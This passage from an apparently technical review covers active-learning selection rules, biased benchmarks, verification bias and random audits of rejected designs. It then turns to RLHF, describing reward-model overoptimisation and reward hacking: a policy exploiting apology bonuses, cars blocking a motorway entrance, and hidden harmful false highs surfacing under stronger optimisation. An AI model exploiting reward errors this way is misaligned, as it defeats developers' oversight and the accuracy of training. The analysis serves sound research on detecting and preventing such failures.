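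In the version shown in the middle column, the second network learned only how far each batch's hits had differed from the surrogate's forecast, and gave no credit for what a test might lead to later. It still achieved 87% to 95% of the full method's gain on the first three screens. Most of the gain therefore seems to have come from correcting the surrogate's systematic errors, and only a little from valuing information for future tests. A team might get much of the same benefit from a better surrogate.

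### What ranking by uncertainty finds

Testing only the most uncertain designs is a common way to improve a model, but it can work very badly for finding good designs. One example comes from the search for molecules in TMC-1, a cold cloud of gas where astronomers keep detecting new ones from their radio signals. In 2021 a group published a list of about 1,500 molecules to look for, each with a predicted abundance and an uncertainty. In *Active Learning for Molecular Discovery*, El-Kholy and Hayman (2026) ranked the molecules that were still undetected at the start of each year from 2022 to 2025, then checked where the next detections stood in each ranking.

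The score in the table is the chance that a molecule detected in the following period ranks above one that was not detected. A random ordering would score 0.5.

| Ranking | Score |
|---|---|
| Model combining seven features, refitted each year | 0.867 |
| Expected strength of the radio signal | 0.706 |
| Predicted abundance plus one standard deviation | 0.426 |
| Most uncertain first | 0.210 |

Ranking by uncertainty was far worse than chance. The surrogate's uncertainty was highest for heavy molecules unlike any known in the cloud, while the 29 later detections were mostly light and similar to known ones. The median uncertainty was 2.08 for the later detections and 3.70 for the molecules never detected. Because abundance is on a logarithmic scale, a bonus of one standard deviation favoured a typical undetected molecule over a typical later detection by a factor of about 40. This bonus was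 large enough to make the optimistic ranking perform poorly too.

This is weaker evidence against optimism than it looks, because the surrogate in this test learned only from molecules that astronomers had detected. Failed searches didn't change its predictions, so the optimistic ranking kept adding the same bonuses. In a real optimistic campaign, a failed search for an unfamiliar molecule would lower both its predicted value and its uncertainty, and the next choice would move elsewhere.

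El-Kholy and Hayman also simulated a search that did learn from failures. It tested five molecules at a time and refitted the seven-feature model after each batch. It chose the highest-scoring molecules, except that it replaced each choice with a random one 10% of the time. It found half of the 63 detected molecules on the list after a median of 200 observations. The best fixed ranking needed 332 and random order about 718. Because the search was close to greedy, this result supports learning from each batch more than exploration. The simulation did not include a version without random choices, so it is unclear whether they helped.

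### One good design, many good designs or a good model

Some of the disagreement arises because the studies measured different things. Rohr, Stein and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmarking the acceleration of materials discovery by sequential learning*, separate three goals: finding any good material, finding all the good materials, and building a model that predicts new ones accurately. These goals can conflict. *Quantifying the performance of machine learning models in materials discovery* (2022) reports that set-ups that find a first target quickly may be slow to find the second and third, and that set-ups that are slow to improve the model's accuracy may be the quickest to find the most good materials.

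The earlier experiment by Ma and Zhao belongs with the third goal. Greedy selection needed 1,800 labelled designs, and random sampling needed 600, to certify that the surrogate would rarely pass over a much better design when choosing from 100 candidates. These figures don't show how quickly each rule finds one good design.

Even for a team that wants the certificate, the threefold difference in training labels becomes a difference of only about 16% in total measurements. Ma and Zhao needed another 6,742 measurements to check the surrogate, whichever way they had trained it, which brought the total to 7,342 with random labels and 8,542 with greedy ones. Choosing the most uncertain designs worked about as well as choosing at random. Weaker guarantees, such as a lower bound on the true value of the chosen design, required only about 250 checking measurements, however many labels the surrogate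 had learned from. The experiment used artificial landscapes and three runs per selection rule.

Sampling rules that favour high values can make a surrogate less accurate than random sampling does. In *From orbital analysis to active learning*, Tchapet Njafa, Teguia Kouam and colleagues (2025) trained a surrogate to predict an energy gap in light-emitting molecules. They started with 50 labelled samples and added 40 batches of ten, with ten runs per rule. The average error was 0.072 electronvolts after random sampling and 0.094, about 30% worse, after sampling for high values with an uncertainty bonus. A rule that combined uncertainty with variety reached 0.069, but that gain over random sampling is smaller than the variation between runs. In replays by Surana and colleagues, random sampling gave the most accurate surrogates in all three fields, though the rules designed to gather information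 came close.

These results are compatible with those from the chemical libraries, where the optimistic rule was competitive or better. Adding a bonus to a high prediction concentrates tests on designs that might be excellent, so the surrogate gets little data about the ordinary designs that largely determine any accuracy score.

Similar goals can favour different methods. Juhlin Onbeck, Staničić and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction targets and surrogate models for active learning of spinel oxygen carriers*, searched another family of oxygen carriers, varying the surrogate and what it learned to predict. All their campaigns used Thompson sampling, so they provide no evidence about greedy selection. Among the four best versions, one found the most materials that could release at least 5% of their weight as oxygen, 155 per run on average, but typically only three that could release 6%. Another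 found the fewest at the 5% level, 134, but typically 34 at the 6% level, so it would better suit a team that can use only one material in its reactor.

### Starting data, budget and the shape of the landscape

Greedy selection is safer with a large, representative starting set, because early false lows are then rarer and smaller. This fits the results from the chemical libraries and from the search for air-separation materials, where the starting data already included most of the best materials. Greedy selection may be riskier in campaigns that start from a few close relatives of a known design, as the LRRK2 campaign did, but none of these studies tests that case directly.

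The choice of selection rule matters most when a campaign is long enough to exhaust the obvious region but too short to test most of the rest. In the dry-reforming search, greedy selection found good materials quickly but ran out of new ones after 12 rounds, so a team with money for only five rounds might never have noticed a problem. The budget for the Jurkat screen was large enough for greedy selection to find about 99% of the hits, so no other rule could do much better.

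In some landscapes, none of the tested rules does much better than random choice. In one of the eight genetic screens, which looked for genes that affect natural killer cells (a type of immune cell), random choice found 11.7% of the hits and TDAL found 12.5%. The best method, which spreads its tests evenly over the candidates and ignores all predictions, found 13.0%, and several others did worse than random. Zhang and colleagues suspected that the hits were too scattered. For each screen, they divided the share of hits among a hit's ten nearest neighbours by the share of hits overall. This ratio ranged from 0.83 to 6.27, where a value below 1 means that a hit's neighbours were less likely than average to be hits. Methods that learned during the campaign tended to beat random choice by more when the ratio was higher.

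Eight screens are too few to establish much, so Zhang and colleagues also made artificial versions by reassigning the same set of values among the same 17,660 candidates. When the hits were scattered almost at random, every method performed about as well as random choice. As the hits became more clustered, TDAL and several of the other methods outperformed random choice. A surrogate that learns from neighbours would be expected to behave this way. If similar designs do not have similar values, a measurement can neither expose a distant false low nor correct a nearby one, and the surrogate's uncertainty estimates are no better founded than its predictions.

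The value of exploring also depends on the quality of those estimates, which varies a lot. The random forest's large uncertainties ruined Thompson sampling in Graff and colleagues' smallest library. A material's weight sets a ceiling on how much oxygen it can release, but Juhlin Onbeck and colleagues found that when a Gaussian process predicted that amount directly, 96.5% of the materials it selected had a random draw above that ceiling. Capping each draw at the ceiling raised the average oxygen release of the tested materials from 4.5% to 5.1% by weight.

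In the same study, changing what the surrogates predicted affected the results more than changing the type of surrogate. When the surrogates predicted the released oxygen directly, the choice between three types changed the average by less than 0.1 percentage points. When they predicted the energies from which that quantity follows, the average rose by 0.65 to 0.81 points. Versions that predicted energies found 279 of the 281 materials at or above the 6% level. A surrogate that learns the right quantity may make fewer large underestimates, which would reduce the need for a selection rule that recovers underrated designs.

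Results about uncertainty may not transfer between fields either. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for protein engineering* (Greenman, Amini and Yang, 2025) tested a range of methods on proteins because it was unclear whether findings from standard and molecular data sets would hold for proteins.

### Benchmarks that leave out the missed designs

A replay can only include designs that somebody has measured. If an earlier campaign used a surrogate to choose which designs to measure, the benchmark is missing the ones that the surrogate wrongly rated low, so exploring to find them cannot improve any rule's results.

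In the six-design campaign, the greedy team measured A, B, C and F but never tested D, the best design. Suppose the team publishes those four results and someone uses them as a benchmark to compare selection rules. Greedy selection finds F, the best design in the benchmark, and scores a regret of zero, although its regret in the full library was 2. Now suppose the published data also include E. With a standard deviation of 3 for each untested design, the optimistic rule tests E and gets a poor result. In the full library it would have tested D next, but D is missing from the benchmark, so exploring uses up a test and cannot find a design better than F.

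Researchers who use replays know about part of this problem. *AI-guided high-throughput discovery of iridium- and ruthenium-free palladium-oxide catalysts* (2026) warns that replaying its own campaign favours the strategies under test, because the pool includes the good catalysts the campaign discovered. Such a pool is richer in good designs than the space a new campaign would search, so every strategy, including random choice, looks better than it would in practice. The comparison can therefore understate how much guidance helps while still hiding what the guidance missed.

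The astronomical test has a related flaw. A molecule counts as a success only if astronomers have looked for it and reported it. Reporting one usually requires laboratory measurements of its radio frequencies and signals bright enough to see, and both conditions probably favour small molecules similar to known ones. A ranking is therefore penalized for putting an unfamiliar molecule near the top if nobody has searched for it, even if it is present in the cloud. El-Kholy and Hayman acknowledge this, and add that the 2021 list may itself have influenced what astronomers searched for. Ranking by uncertainty might still be a bad way to find molecules, but its score of 0.210 partly reflects which molecules astronomers have looked for. The hiring study had the same problem with applicants nobody had interviewed.

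Biased samples also distort the surrogates' scores. *A systematic analysis of regression models for protein engineering* (Michael, Kæstel-Hansen and colleagues, 2024) shows that conclusions about which model predicts best can change dramatically with the measure used and the definition of generalising to new proteins.

The best protection is a library in which every design has a known value and was chosen before any surrogate could influence the selection. Graff and colleagues' libraries come close, which is why they could count the molecules that greedy selection missed. Such libraries are usually practical only when the measurement is a calculation. Even then, a search can't find designs that the library's makers left out. Of 101 molecules that astronomers have reported in TMC-1 and that were not in the original training data, 37 are not on the 2021 list, so no way of ordering that list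 could have found them. El-Kholy and Hayman rebuilt a much larger pool of about 8.9 million structures from the same databases, and it contained only 13 of the 37.

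## How can a campaign find out what it has missed?

A campaign's records contain results only for the designs the team chose. In the six-design campaign, the team chose A, B, C and F, and their measurements could not show that D was worth 9. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*, prove a general version of this for filters that select some items for review and discard the rest, such as a search for documents relevant to a lawsuit. A team that checks only the selected items would get the same results even if every discarded item were relevant, so it cannot rule that out without further assumptions. A surrogate supplies further assumptions, but those are what the team needs to check.

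*El Agente Fármaco* (2026), a paper on an AI system for drug discovery, reanalyses a campaign that tested 1,521 molecules from a library of 1.7 billion. The 450 tested molecules that ranked in the top 10,000 included 176 hits, or 39%. The other 1,071 included 122 hits, or 11%. People or software had picked those 1,071 molecules too, and the paper warns that its hit rates do not describe the library. The 11% rate therefore doesn't show that the whole library contains nearly 200 million hits.

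### The same problem in medical testing

Researchers evaluate a medical test by comparing its results with those of a definitive test. The definitive test is often invasive or expensive, so many patients with negative results never have it. For example, *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* explains that doctors recommend a prostate biopsy only for men whose level of a blood protein, PSA, is above a threshold. They therefore know little about how many men below the threshold have cancer. The resulting error in estimates of the test's accuracy is called partial verification bias.

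Suppose 1,000 people take a test and 100 of them have the disease:

| Test result | Has the disease | Healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 60 | 90 |
| Negative | 40 | 810 |

The test detects 60% of ill people (its sensitivity) and clears 90% of healthy people (its specificity). The next table shows what researchers would calculate if they counted only the people who had the definitive test.

| Who has the definitive test | Apparent sensitivity | Apparent specificity |
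|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 60% | 90% |
| All positives and a random tenth of negatives | 94% | 47% |
| Positives only | 100% | 0% |

If only people who test positive get the definitive test, researchers won't find the 40 missed cases, and the first test will seem to detect everyone who is ill. If they also give the definitive test to a random tenth of the people who test negative, they would find about four missed cases. They could then multiply by ten to estimate the total missed and correct their estimate of the first test's sensitivity.

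In a campaign, a high prediction corresponds to a positive result, a measurement to the definitive test, and a false low to a missed case. The share of positives who are really ill is 40% in every row, so you can't tell from it how many cases were missed. Likewise, a team can know the hit rate among its chosen designs without knowing what it missed. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) also connects verification bias to machine learning, where researchers call the problem "selective labels".

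In simulations reported in *Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias* (Tang, Blasingame and colleagues, 2026), estimates of sensitivity were 13 percentage points too high on average when they didn't account for how patients had been selected for checking. Weighting the results correctly removed nearly all of this bias.

The corrected estimate can still be imprecise. Tang and colleagues also studied an algorithm that searches health records for recurrences of breast cancer. Reviewers had read every record, so the team knew that the algorithm had detected 68 of the 108 recurrences within three years, a sensitivity of 63%. The team then simulated checking all the flagged patients and a random 125 of the roughly 2,370 others. Such a sample contains about two of the 40 missed cases on average, and 95% of the sensitivity estimates fell between about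 45% and 87%.

### Random checks of rejected designs

To learn about rejected designs, a team has to measure some of them, and chance rather than the surrogate should decide which. Suppose a team has rejected a million designs. It measures 300 of them at random, and none beats the incumbent. If a share p of the rejects were better than the incumbent, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)^300. This equals 5% when

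p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01.

The team can therefore be 95% confident that at most about 1% of the rejects would beat the incumbent. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) gives surgeons a simple version of this rule. If a complication has not occurred in n operations, and n is more than 30, the upper limit on its probability is 3/n.

One per cent of a million is still 10,000 better designs. Ruling out smaller numbers takes many more measurements:

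| Better designs to rule out, among a million rejects | Random measurements needed, if none beats the incumbent |
|---|---|
| 10,000 or more | 300 |
| 1,000 or more | 3,000 |
| 100 or more | 29,500 |
| 10 or more | 259,000 |
| Any | 950,000 |

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that no other way of choosing which rejects to measure can do much better unless the team knows something about where the better designs are. If m better designs lie at random places among N rejects, a team that makes T measurements has at most an mT/N chance of finding one, so it needs on the order of N/m measurements.

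The guarantee is also weaker than it may seem. A team with no surrogate could match it by measuring 300 random designs and keeping the best, because the chance that all 300 miss the top 1% is 0.99^300, or about 5%. The guarantee assumes exact measurements. If a better design had only an 80% chance of measuring above the incumbent, the limit would rise from 1% to about 1.2%.

A team that wants many good designs also needs to know what share of them it has found. Suppose its campaign found 500 designs above some standard, and a random sample of 300 rejects contains no others. The rejects could still include nearly 10,000 more, in which case the campaign found only 5% of the good designs. Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, warns of this problem in document searches, where a small sample of the unretrieved documents may contain nothing relevant and falsely suggest that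 the search found everything.

### Sampling by category

A random sample of the whole pool can miss a small group. Suppose one kind of design makes up 1% of the rejects, and half the designs of that kind beat the incumbent. A random sample of 300 rejects would include about three designs of that kind, and would have a 22% chance of including none of the better ones. If the team instead divided the rejects into 20 kinds and measured 15 of each, the chance of missing all the better designs of this kind would be about one in 33,000.

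When the team samples some groups more heavily than others, it has to weight the results. Each measured design represents the number of designs in its group divided by the number measured:

| Group of rejects | Designs | Measured | Better than the incumbent | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted just below the incumbent | 100,000 | 200 | 4 | 2,000 |
| Predicted far below the incumbent | 900,000 | 100 | 1 | 9,000 |

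The weighted estimate is 11,000 better designs, or 1.1% of the rejects. Without weights, five successes in 300 would give about 17,000. The weighted estimate is very uncertain because most of it comes from a single design in the lower group. The team should still sample that group, because the worst false lows are there. The same weighting works for any sampling rule that gives every design a known, nonzero chance of selection.

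*The Data Problem in Software Vulnerability Analysis* (2026), a review of research papers, used this approach to check its own screening. A second reader rechecked 122 of the 591 excluded papers, including at least two from each of 41 categories. By a weighted estimate, 4.5% of the excluded papers were wrongly excluded (95% confidence interval 0.7% to 8.4%). That implies about 21 more eligible papers among the 469 that nobody rechecked.

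The review points out that this figure does not cover papers its searches never returned. Checks in design campaigns have the same limitation. In the LRRK2 campaign, a random check of the 25,000 candidates would reveal nothing about the billions of compounds the filters had removed.

Concentrating the checks where misses seem most likely may not help much. In Tang and colleagues' simulations, it reduced the error by only about 4% even when missed cases were strongly clustered in high-risk groups. It gave no consistent benefit in the breast cancer data.

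### Checking winners and comparing them with fresh draws

A team may also want to know how well its surrogate chooses from a new set of candidates. Ma and Zhao propose two audits for this. In each audit, the team repeatedly draws a new random pool of designs and finds the one with the highest prediction (the winner).

- **Winner audit:** the team measures the winner and records whether its prediction was too high by more than a set tolerance.
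- **Fresh-draw audit:** the team measures the winner and one more design drawn at random, and records whether the new design is better by more than a tolerance ε.

The winner audit requires fairly few tests. If about 300 winners in a row pass, the team can be 95% confident that the surrogate overpredicts at most 1% of winners by more than the tolerance. But a surrogate can pass while ranking the best designs far too low. At the end of the six-design campaign, F has the highest prediction, 7, which is exactly right, so F would pass. A fresh random draw from the six designs would pick D one time in six, and testing D would show that it is worth 2 more than F.

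The fresh-draw audit also bounds regret. Let q be the probability that a fresh draw beats the winner of a pool of N − 1 designs by more than ε. Then the winner of a pool of N designs is worse than the best design in that pool by more than ε with probability at most Nq. To see why, suppose some design in the pool beats the winner by more than ε. Removing that design does not change the winner, so we can treat it as a fresh draw that beats the winner of the other N − 1 by more than ε. The probability of this is at most q for each design, and adding over the N designs gives Nq.

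This guarantee takes many measurements because of the factor N. Suppose a team wants to show that, when choosing from 100 designs, its surrogate falls short by more than ε at most 10% of the time. It has to show that q is at most 0.1%, which takes 2,995 rounds without a failure, or 5,990 measurements. Ma and Zhao prove that for any audit that gives this guarantee, the number of measurements must grow in proportion to N. Their proof places excellent designs in one of many small regions where the surrogate's predictions are low. The auditor can't tell from the predictions which region it is, and so has to search blindly.

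Even a perfect surrogate can fail this audit, because a fresh draw is sometimes better than everything in the pool. With no ties and ε = 0, a fresh draw beats the best of 99 other designs 1% of the time. The bound for a pool of 100 is then 100%, although the surrogate's regret is zero. Ma and Zhao suggest counting only the better fresh draws that the surrogate ranked below the winner and so would have passed over. This removes the problem without extra measurements.

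A much smaller audit can still help a team compare surrogates. Ma and Zhao tested 432 surrogates on problems with known answers, using 120 rounds of the fresh-draw audit for each. Across six sets of conditions, the rank correlation between the audit's failure rate and actual regret was 0.80 to 0.94. The correlation between R², a standard measure of accuracy, and regret ranged in strength from 0.33 to 0.80. An audit applies only to the surrogate tested, so the team needs a new audit after retraining.

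### Repairing a surrogate that fails

If a surrogate fails the fresh-draw audit, the team must choose which predictions to correct. In Ma and Zhao's repair experiment, described earlier, correcting the highest predictions first worked after 50 to 530 corrections, while correcting predictions in random order had not worked after 6,400.

Making corrections in random order did badly because it left many errors in place. Ma and Zhao had overestimated 0.5% to 20% of 12,000 artificial designs by a tenth of the range of values. After 6,400 random corrections, nearly half of those overestimates remained, and the surrogate could keep choosing those designs.

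The experiment included only overestimates, so it provides no evidence about repairing false lows. A team that corrects predictions from highest to lowest reaches false lows late. If the surrogate wrongly ranked an excellent design 9,000th out of 12,000, the team would need 9,000 corrections to reach it, compared with an average of about 6,000 if it made corrections in random order.

### Dividing the budget

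A team can set its budget for random checks by deciding how large a miss would change its plans. If it would continue the campaign after learning that 2% of the rejects were better than the incumbent, it needs about 150 checks (3/0.02). The benefit of further checks falls quickly. If none finds a better design, the upper limit on the share of rejects that beat the incumbent is 3% after 100 checks, 1.5% after 200, and 1% after 300.

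The team can spread these checks through the campaign. El-Kholy and Hayman's simulated search made 10% of its choices at random. In a campaign the size of the LRRK2 one, that share would come to about 67 random checks, which would give an upper limit of about 4%. Early checks also provide the surrogate with data from regions it would otherwise neglect.

A team has good reason to save some checks until the incumbent stops improving. More greedy tests are then less likely to help, and the team cannot tell from the usual stopping rules whether the campaign has succeeded or is stuck. The team should not spend the whole reserve on checks, because it will need money to explore around any better design they find.

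Random checks work best when a campaign has missed many good designs. If only one design in a million beats the incumbent, 300 checks have a 0.03% chance of finding one. A team looking for such rare designs would do better to spend most of its exploration budget on optimistic selection, a more varied search or a different generator.

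## Does the same asymmetry affect reward models for language models?

Developers often train a language model on people's judgements of its answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People cannot judge every answer the model gives during training, so developers ask them to compare a limited number of pairs of answers. Developers then fit a second model, called a reward model, to these comparisons and use its scores in place of human judgement. This process is similar enough to a design campaign to produce the same asymmetry, although several differences weaken the effect.

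### Responses as designs

The second model, called the reward model, is the surrogate. The language model in training, called the policy, is the optimizer, because training makes it produce responses with higher predicted rewards. Each possible response to a prompt is a design, and its true value is how good people would judge it to be. Training usually subtracts a penalty from the predicted reward, equal to a weight β times the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities have shifted from the starting model's.

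According to *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), when the reward model stays fixed, the predicted reward usually keeps rising, but the true reward rises only for a while and then often falls. Researchers call this overoptimisation, and the optimizer's curse partly explains it. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. The policy exploited this until training collapsed.

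Suppose the developers now ask people to compare the policy's current responses. The apologies are in the new data, so retraining can lower their scores. If the reward model instead underrates short, direct answers, the policy learns to give fewer of them, so the new data contain little evidence that could raise their scores.

### What repeated retraining corrects

Several developers already repeat the whole loop, and *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) describes a wider shift towards updating the reward model and the policy together. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, measured what four rounds of it achieve. A reward model with 7 billion parameters stood in for the human judges, and the team treated its scores as the truth. The policy had 410 million parameters, and the reward models it trained against had 70 or 160 million. Each round went as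 follows:

1. The latest policy gave two responses to each of 1,000 instructions.
2. The judge picked the better response in each pair.
3. The team trained a new reward model on the comparisons.
4. It trained the policy against that reward model for 6,000 steps.

Nearly every version of the experiment had eight runs. In the first round, true scores fell below zero once the policy had moved far from its starting point. By the fourth round, policies that restarted from the original model each round still had positive true scores at the same distance, and the predicted and true scores were closer together. Training each reward model on all the comparisons so far worked better than using only the latest ones or a sample. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and every version still showed a little overoptimisation after the fourth.

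Retraining the reward model did not always fix an overoptimised policy. When each round continued from the previous round's policy, the policy overoptimised again in round two, and its average true score did not rise above zero in rounds three and four. Its responses had also become less varied, like the proposals of the narrowed generators described earlier.

Wolf and colleagues did not measure what happened to underrated responses. They compared the reward models with the judge on 2,000 new instructions, but the policies themselves wrote the responses. A good response that the policy had stopped giving would be missing from both the training data and the test. The results are good evidence that retraining corrects false highs, but they don't show whether it corrects false lows. The team could have tested this with little extra work, because its judge was a model and could also have scored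 responses from other sources.

### Why an underrated response may still get a label

Greedy selection never tests a design with a low enough prediction, but a policy chooses its responses at random. If training fully optimises the penalised reward, the probability of a response y is proportional to

π₀(y) · e^(r̂(y)/β),

where π₀ is its probability under the starting model and r̂ is its predicted reward. An underrated response becomes rarer but never impossible. Suppose the starting model gives two responses equally often, and the reward model scores the better one 1 point below the other.

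| Penalty weight β | Share of responses that are the better one | Average number of responses until it appears |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 4 |
| 0.5 | 12% | 8 |
| 0.2 | 0.7% | 149 |
| 0.1 | 0.005% | 22,027 |

People would soon see the better response and could correct its score if the penalty were heavy, but with a light penalty the policy behaves almost like greedy selection.

The penalty helps less when the starting model rarely gives a good response, because it keeps that response rare. In *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024) prove how long this can last under direct preference optimization (DPO), a common method that trains the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. The policy's own probabilities imply a reward for each response. In a problem with only two possible responses, DPO with fresh comparisons in every round can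 miss the better one for ½e^(1/(8β)) rounds, where β is the penalty's weight. That is about 260 rounds when β is 0.02 and 134,000 when it is 0.01, and the probability of such a failure does not shrink as β gets smaller. This can happen without any misleading labels, because the policy may never produce the better response and so never learn from it.

Comparisons also carry less information than direct measurements. Reward models usually assume that people prefer response A to response B with probability

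1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))),

where r is the true reward. Only the difference matters. If the reward model adds 2 points to every response with an apology, and both responses apologise, the error cancels out and the comparison cannot expose it. Once a policy apologises in every response, comparing its responses with one another no longer corrects that false high. People have to compare them with something else, such as a response from the starting model.

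The labels are also noisy. Under this formula, if one response is truly 1 point better than another, people still prefer the worse one 27% of the time. *Sail into the Headwind* (Rashidinejad and Tian, 2024) shows that such errors can create harmful false lows. For DPO and several related methods trained on a fixed set of comparisons, it constructs a problem in which the starting policy is already the best available, but its best response appears in few comparisons. With a probability of at least about 10%, that response loses by chance and training lowers the policy's true reward by more than 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Methods that penalise distance from the starting model have the same weakness. Further rounds might correct the mistake, but by then the policy would give the response less often.

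Reward models also generalise much more widely than the surrogate in the six-design campaign. A comparison on one prompt can change scores on thousands of others, and each new prompt may bring out different behaviour. As in contextual bandit problems, this variety could expose some false lows without deliberate exploration. But wide generalisation can also spread errors. For example, a reward model may learn to prefer apologies on prompts where they are appropriate, then apply that preference where they are not. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) warns that reward models can generalise badly even when every label is correct.

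### Adding optimism to preference training

Xie and colleagues' remedy, XPO, applies the optimism argument to DPO. It adds one term to the quantity that training minimises:

α · Σ ln π(ỹᵢ),

where the ỹᵢ are responses drawn from the starting model, π is the new policy and α sets the strength of the effect. The term lowers the probability of familiar responses, which leaves more for unfamiliar ones. XPO also pairs each response from the current policy with one from the starting model, so people do not only compare the policy with itself.

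It may not be obvious why this counts as optimism. For the best possible policy, the earlier formula gives

V = r(y) − β ln(π(y)/π₀(y)),

where V is the highest penalised reward achievable on that prompt. Suppose a familiar response has a reward of 0.5 and β is 0.1. If the policy gives it as often as the starting model did, V is 0.5. If the policy gives it a tenth as often, V is 0.73. Making familiar responses rarer therefore amounts to assuming that there is something better to find.

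Xie and colleagues prove that XPO avoids the exponential dependence on 1/β, although their bound still grows exponentially with the range of the rewards. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) proposes a different sampling scheme whose regret bound is polynomial in every model parameter. XPO's measured gains were small. After three rounds with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, XPO scored 29.4 on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2 and 27.2 on Arena-Hard, compared with 27.3 and 24.9 for DPO. Xie and colleagues caution that a different random seed can change such scores by 3 to 4 points.

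Li, Oh and Li (2025), in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, found a flaw in the theory behind some similar methods, which fit rewards to the comparisons while also making the highest achievable penalised reward as large as possible. With the usual KL penalty, the second aim has no effect on the policy, because adding the same constant to every reward increases the bonus without changing any comparison. Practical versions, including XPO, worked because they departed from this formula. The paper proposes a family of bonuses that provably favour responses the starting model rarely gives. The simplest one lowers the policy's probability of responses drawn from the starting model, and in practice the paper applies it only to responses that lost their comparison.

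They tested three versions on two models. The table shows how often each method's responses beat those of the original model.

| Method | Mistral | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 78.4% | 73.1% |
| XPO | 79.7% | 72.4% |
| New bonuses | 79.7–81.0% | 74.3–75.0% |

The new bonuses helped more when good answers were rare. In another experiment, the team trained models on about 12,000 mathematics problems, after removing those that the starting model could solve within two attempts. With 16 attempts per problem, the DPO model solved 57.8% of olympiad problems, and the models trained with the bonuses solved 64.6–65.8%. On problems from the 2025 AIME, an American competition, the DPO model solved 23.2% and the models trained with the bonuses solved 28.2–29.5%. A program checked the answers, so this experiment shows the benefit of finding rare good answers, not of correcting a reward model that underrated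 them.

Some newer methods estimate uncertainty directly. *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026) adds an uncertainty bonus to each predicted reward before computing the next policy, much as GP-UCB does for designs. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) uses uncertainty to choose which responses to compare. Its 9-billion-parameter policy generates 16 responses to each prompt. An ensemble of 100 small networks predicts which response in each pair a judge would prefer, and the judge compares the pair on which the predictions vary most. The judge was again a model. With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, this method matched conventional training with 200,000, though part of the gain came from updating the policy and reward model after every 64 comparisons.

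This method can only pick from responses that the policy produces. A good response with a probability of one in 10,000 has only a 0.16% chance of being among the 16. The policy also samples each word or word fragment from only the five most likely options, so a response containing a less likely one can't appear, however uncertain the reward model would be about it.

### Errors that only a stronger optimizer finds

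Wolf and colleagues' results mostly support the claim that repeated retraining removes the errors a policy exploits, which is much weaker than the claim that it makes a reward model accurate everywhere. Experiments that deliberately look for exploitable errors also mostly support the weaker claim. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained a policy to find unfamiliar, poor responses that a reward model scored highly. Adding these to the reward model's training data made later RLHF more stable. In a simulated navigation task, *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (2019) reduced false highs before deployment by asking for labels on invented behaviour, including behaviour chosen for its high predicted reward. Searching where scores are high exposes false highs but is not a way to find false lows.

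Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, tested repeated correction on simulated control problems instead of language models. In one problem, a reward for high average speed led self-driving cars to block a motorway entrance so that other vehicles could not join. In each round, the team trained a policy on the current reward, compared its behaviour with that of a reference policy, and corrected the reward. When the original reward had ranked a pair of behaviours wrongly, the method favoured lowering the score of the worse one over raising the score of the better one, though this bias weakened over the rounds. On all four problems, policies trained on the repaired rewards behaved better than the reference policy.

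They guarantee only that, under several assumptions, the policy is at least as good as the reference policy once it stops changing. The policy may still be far from the best possible, and the reward may still be wrong about behaviour that neither policy shows. When the team optimised the repaired rewards for longer than during the repair, performance held up on the traffic problem and on one about pandemic restrictions, but eventually got worse on a problem about giving insulin to a diabetic patient.

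In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) found a related failure in other control tasks, where a learned reward that had worked for the policy trained alongside it could fail to train a new policy from scratch. In Wolf and colleagues' experiment too, the distributions of predicted and true scores diverged again in every round once the policy had moved far enough from its start. These results are evidence against the claim that retraining makes a reward model accurate everywhere.

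A calculation shows how a false high can go undetected. Suppose one in a million of the starting model's responses is of a harmful kind that the reward model scores 2 points above everything else. The developers train the policy fully and then collect 1,000 comparisons covering 2,000 responses.

| Penalty weight β | Share of responses that are harmful | Chance that the comparisons include one |
|---|---|---|
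| 1 | 0.0007% | 1.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.005% | 10% |
| 0.2 | 2.2% | Almost 100% |
| 0.1 | 99.8% | Almost 100% |

At a β of 0.5, the developers would probably see no sign of the error. If anyone later used the same reward model with a β of 0.1, nearly every response would be harmful. A more capable policy or a longer search could have a similar effect. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that the gap between predicted and true reward grows predictably with the strength of optimisation.

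This suggests lowering the penalty in stages and collecting new comparisons at each stage. At a β of 0.2, about 42 of the 1,000 comparisons would pair a harmful response with a harmless one, which is enough to expose the error while it is still rare. At 0.1, only about four would, because both responses would be harmful in almost every pair.

False lows usually reduce performance, since the policy gives an acceptable answer where a better one was possible. They can matter for safety if the underrated response is the careful one, such as admitting that the answer is unknown. But a hidden false high is usually more dangerous, because stronger optimisation moves the policy towards it. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) therefore lowers the scores of unfamiliar responses when choosing the best of many candidates. In one example, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer in the top 0.2% of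 all responses, and the caution score correctly flagged it as unfamiliar. The same rule would penalise an unfamiliar answer that was right, so it is better suited to choosing what to give users than to choosing what to label.
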